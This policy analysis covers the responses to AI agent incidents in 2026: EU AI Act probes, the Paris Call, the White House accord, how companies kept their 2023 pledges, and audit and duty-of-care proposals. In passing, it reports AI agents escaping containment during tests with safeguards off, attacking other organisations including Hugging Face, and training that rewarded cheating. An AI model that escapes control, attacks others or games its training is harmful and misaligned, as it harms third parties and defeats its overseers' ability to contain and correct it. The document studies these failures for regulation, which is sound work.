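The European Union could respond under an existing law, the AI Act. Since August the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports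 that it was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6.

The case may depend on an exemption for research, since the attacks took place during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption does apply, Europe's binding law will not cover the kind of failure that prompted the investigation.

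The Paris Call is weaker than either law. The Next Web reported in November that the call's signatories, who include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes, support for regulation fell most when every firm in an industry took part, so these absences should make the Paris Call less likely to pre-empt a law. The White House accord is more likely to pre-empt one, because the heads or presidents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed it.

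### What companies did with their 2023 pledges

The accord had a precedent in the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but Congress has still not passed a general AI safety law. The commitments outlasted the executive order on AI that Biden issued later in 2023, which Trump rescinded in 2025.

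Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept their word. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. Each of the 16 companies scored 1 on an indicator if it had itself published enough evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024, and 0 if it had not. Two researchers independently assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

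| Group or commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group | 74% |
| The other ten companies | 41% |
| Labelling and tracing AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The overall average is somewhat inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the four indicators on labelling them. Without those indicators, the average falls to about 47%. The figure for model weight security comes from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores are consistent only with 17%.

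A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The theory of rewards for measurable work would predict this difference if customers give the rewards. A law would matter most for commitments that don't attract customers, such as protecting model weights.

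These scores suggest that voluntary pledges are a poor substitute for law, but they don't show that the pledges prevented legislation. They also don't show what the pledges achieved, since some companies would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, so that outsiders can distinguish those changes from what the companies would have done without it.

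The 2026 accord only partly meets this recommendation. It calls for external auditors, but publishing their findings is not among its four steps. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee the agreement, but a committee without legal powers could do little about a company that ignored the agreement.

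### Whether audits and duties reach the cause

AI Central criticises the main proposals of early September for not addressing what went wrong at OpenAI. The company's agents escaped during a test run with safety systems deliberately switched off, which the security researcher Dan Guido called "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The Senate's duty of care, OpenAI's call for audits and incident reports, and Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside AI companies do not specify how to isolate a test, manage flaws in internal systems or decide when to disable safeguards.

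AI Central adds that large developers can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than small ones, and concludes that preventing another escape is not the main aim of the proposals. The cost argument is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about motives, because a company can benefit from a rule and still believe the rule is needed.

Unlike a specific rule, a general duty can cover causes nobody has identified yet. A rule written in August to close the gap that the agents used in July would not have prevented the September lapse, when an agent got out through a different gap. Nor would it have covered the training that rewarded cheating, or the decision to let a test continue after an alert. A duty to take reasonable precautions could cover all of these. It would also stay relevant longer. Hyperdimensional warned in June that a safety standard written then might be irrelevant by September.

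The weakness of a general duty is that someone has to decide what it requires. Reuters could not establish what the Senate negotiators meant by "reasonable". If a court decides only after a disaster, the duty affects what a developer's engineers do beforehand only as much as the company fears losing the case. The duty's wording could also leave some models out. According to AI Central, the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. A duty to design safe *products* might not have applied to the unreleased model, just as Europe's research exemption might protect similar work.

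A law can combine the two approaches. Warner's bill would have let a safety board set technical standards and security controls, and a board can revise its standards more easily than Congress can amend a law. California's recommendations cover models during training as well as after release, and would require companies to have independently verified plans for containing those models. These later proposals address much of AI Central's criticism, but neither is law.

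### What a few months in Washington can show

Nobody can observe what Congress would have done in the autumn of 2026 without the accord. Alarm over AI led to both the accord and the bills, much as a death in a hospital creates pressure both to retrain staff and to redesign equipment. The bills also faced other obstacles, including a short legislative calendar, a president who saw no need for a law and a dispute over state powers.

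The absence of a law is therefore very weak evidence about whether the accord made one less likely. Suppose Congress had a 5% chance of passing a law by December without the accord and a 2% chance with it. The accord would have cut the chance by more than half, but Congress would almost certainly have passed nothing either way.

Public attention did not disappear after the accord. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Some of them were probably more concerned about electricity bills than rogue agents, and nobody knows what the figure would have been without the accord. Still, the opportunity for further action had not obviously passed by November.

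The new Congress will not settle the question quickly. After the first 737 MAX crash, Congress took more than two years to reform aircraft certification. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them to pass a law that Trump opposed. If no law passes, his opposition will explain that at least as well as the accord does. Even if one passes, the accord may have delayed it or prepared the way for it.

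Researchers could test whether the accord displaced legislation by comparing AI bills on audits with those on whistleblowers. The accord covers audits and internal controls, but not legal protection for employees who report dangers, while the election and Trump's opposition affected both subjects. If the accord displaced legislation, support for the audit bills should have fallen after September 29 relative to support for the whistleblower bills. Researchers could count each bill's sponsors before and after that date, and compare successive drafts to see whether negotiators removed requirements that the accord had made voluntary. The two subjects differ in other ways, so interviews with the negotiators would help establish why any requirements disappeared.
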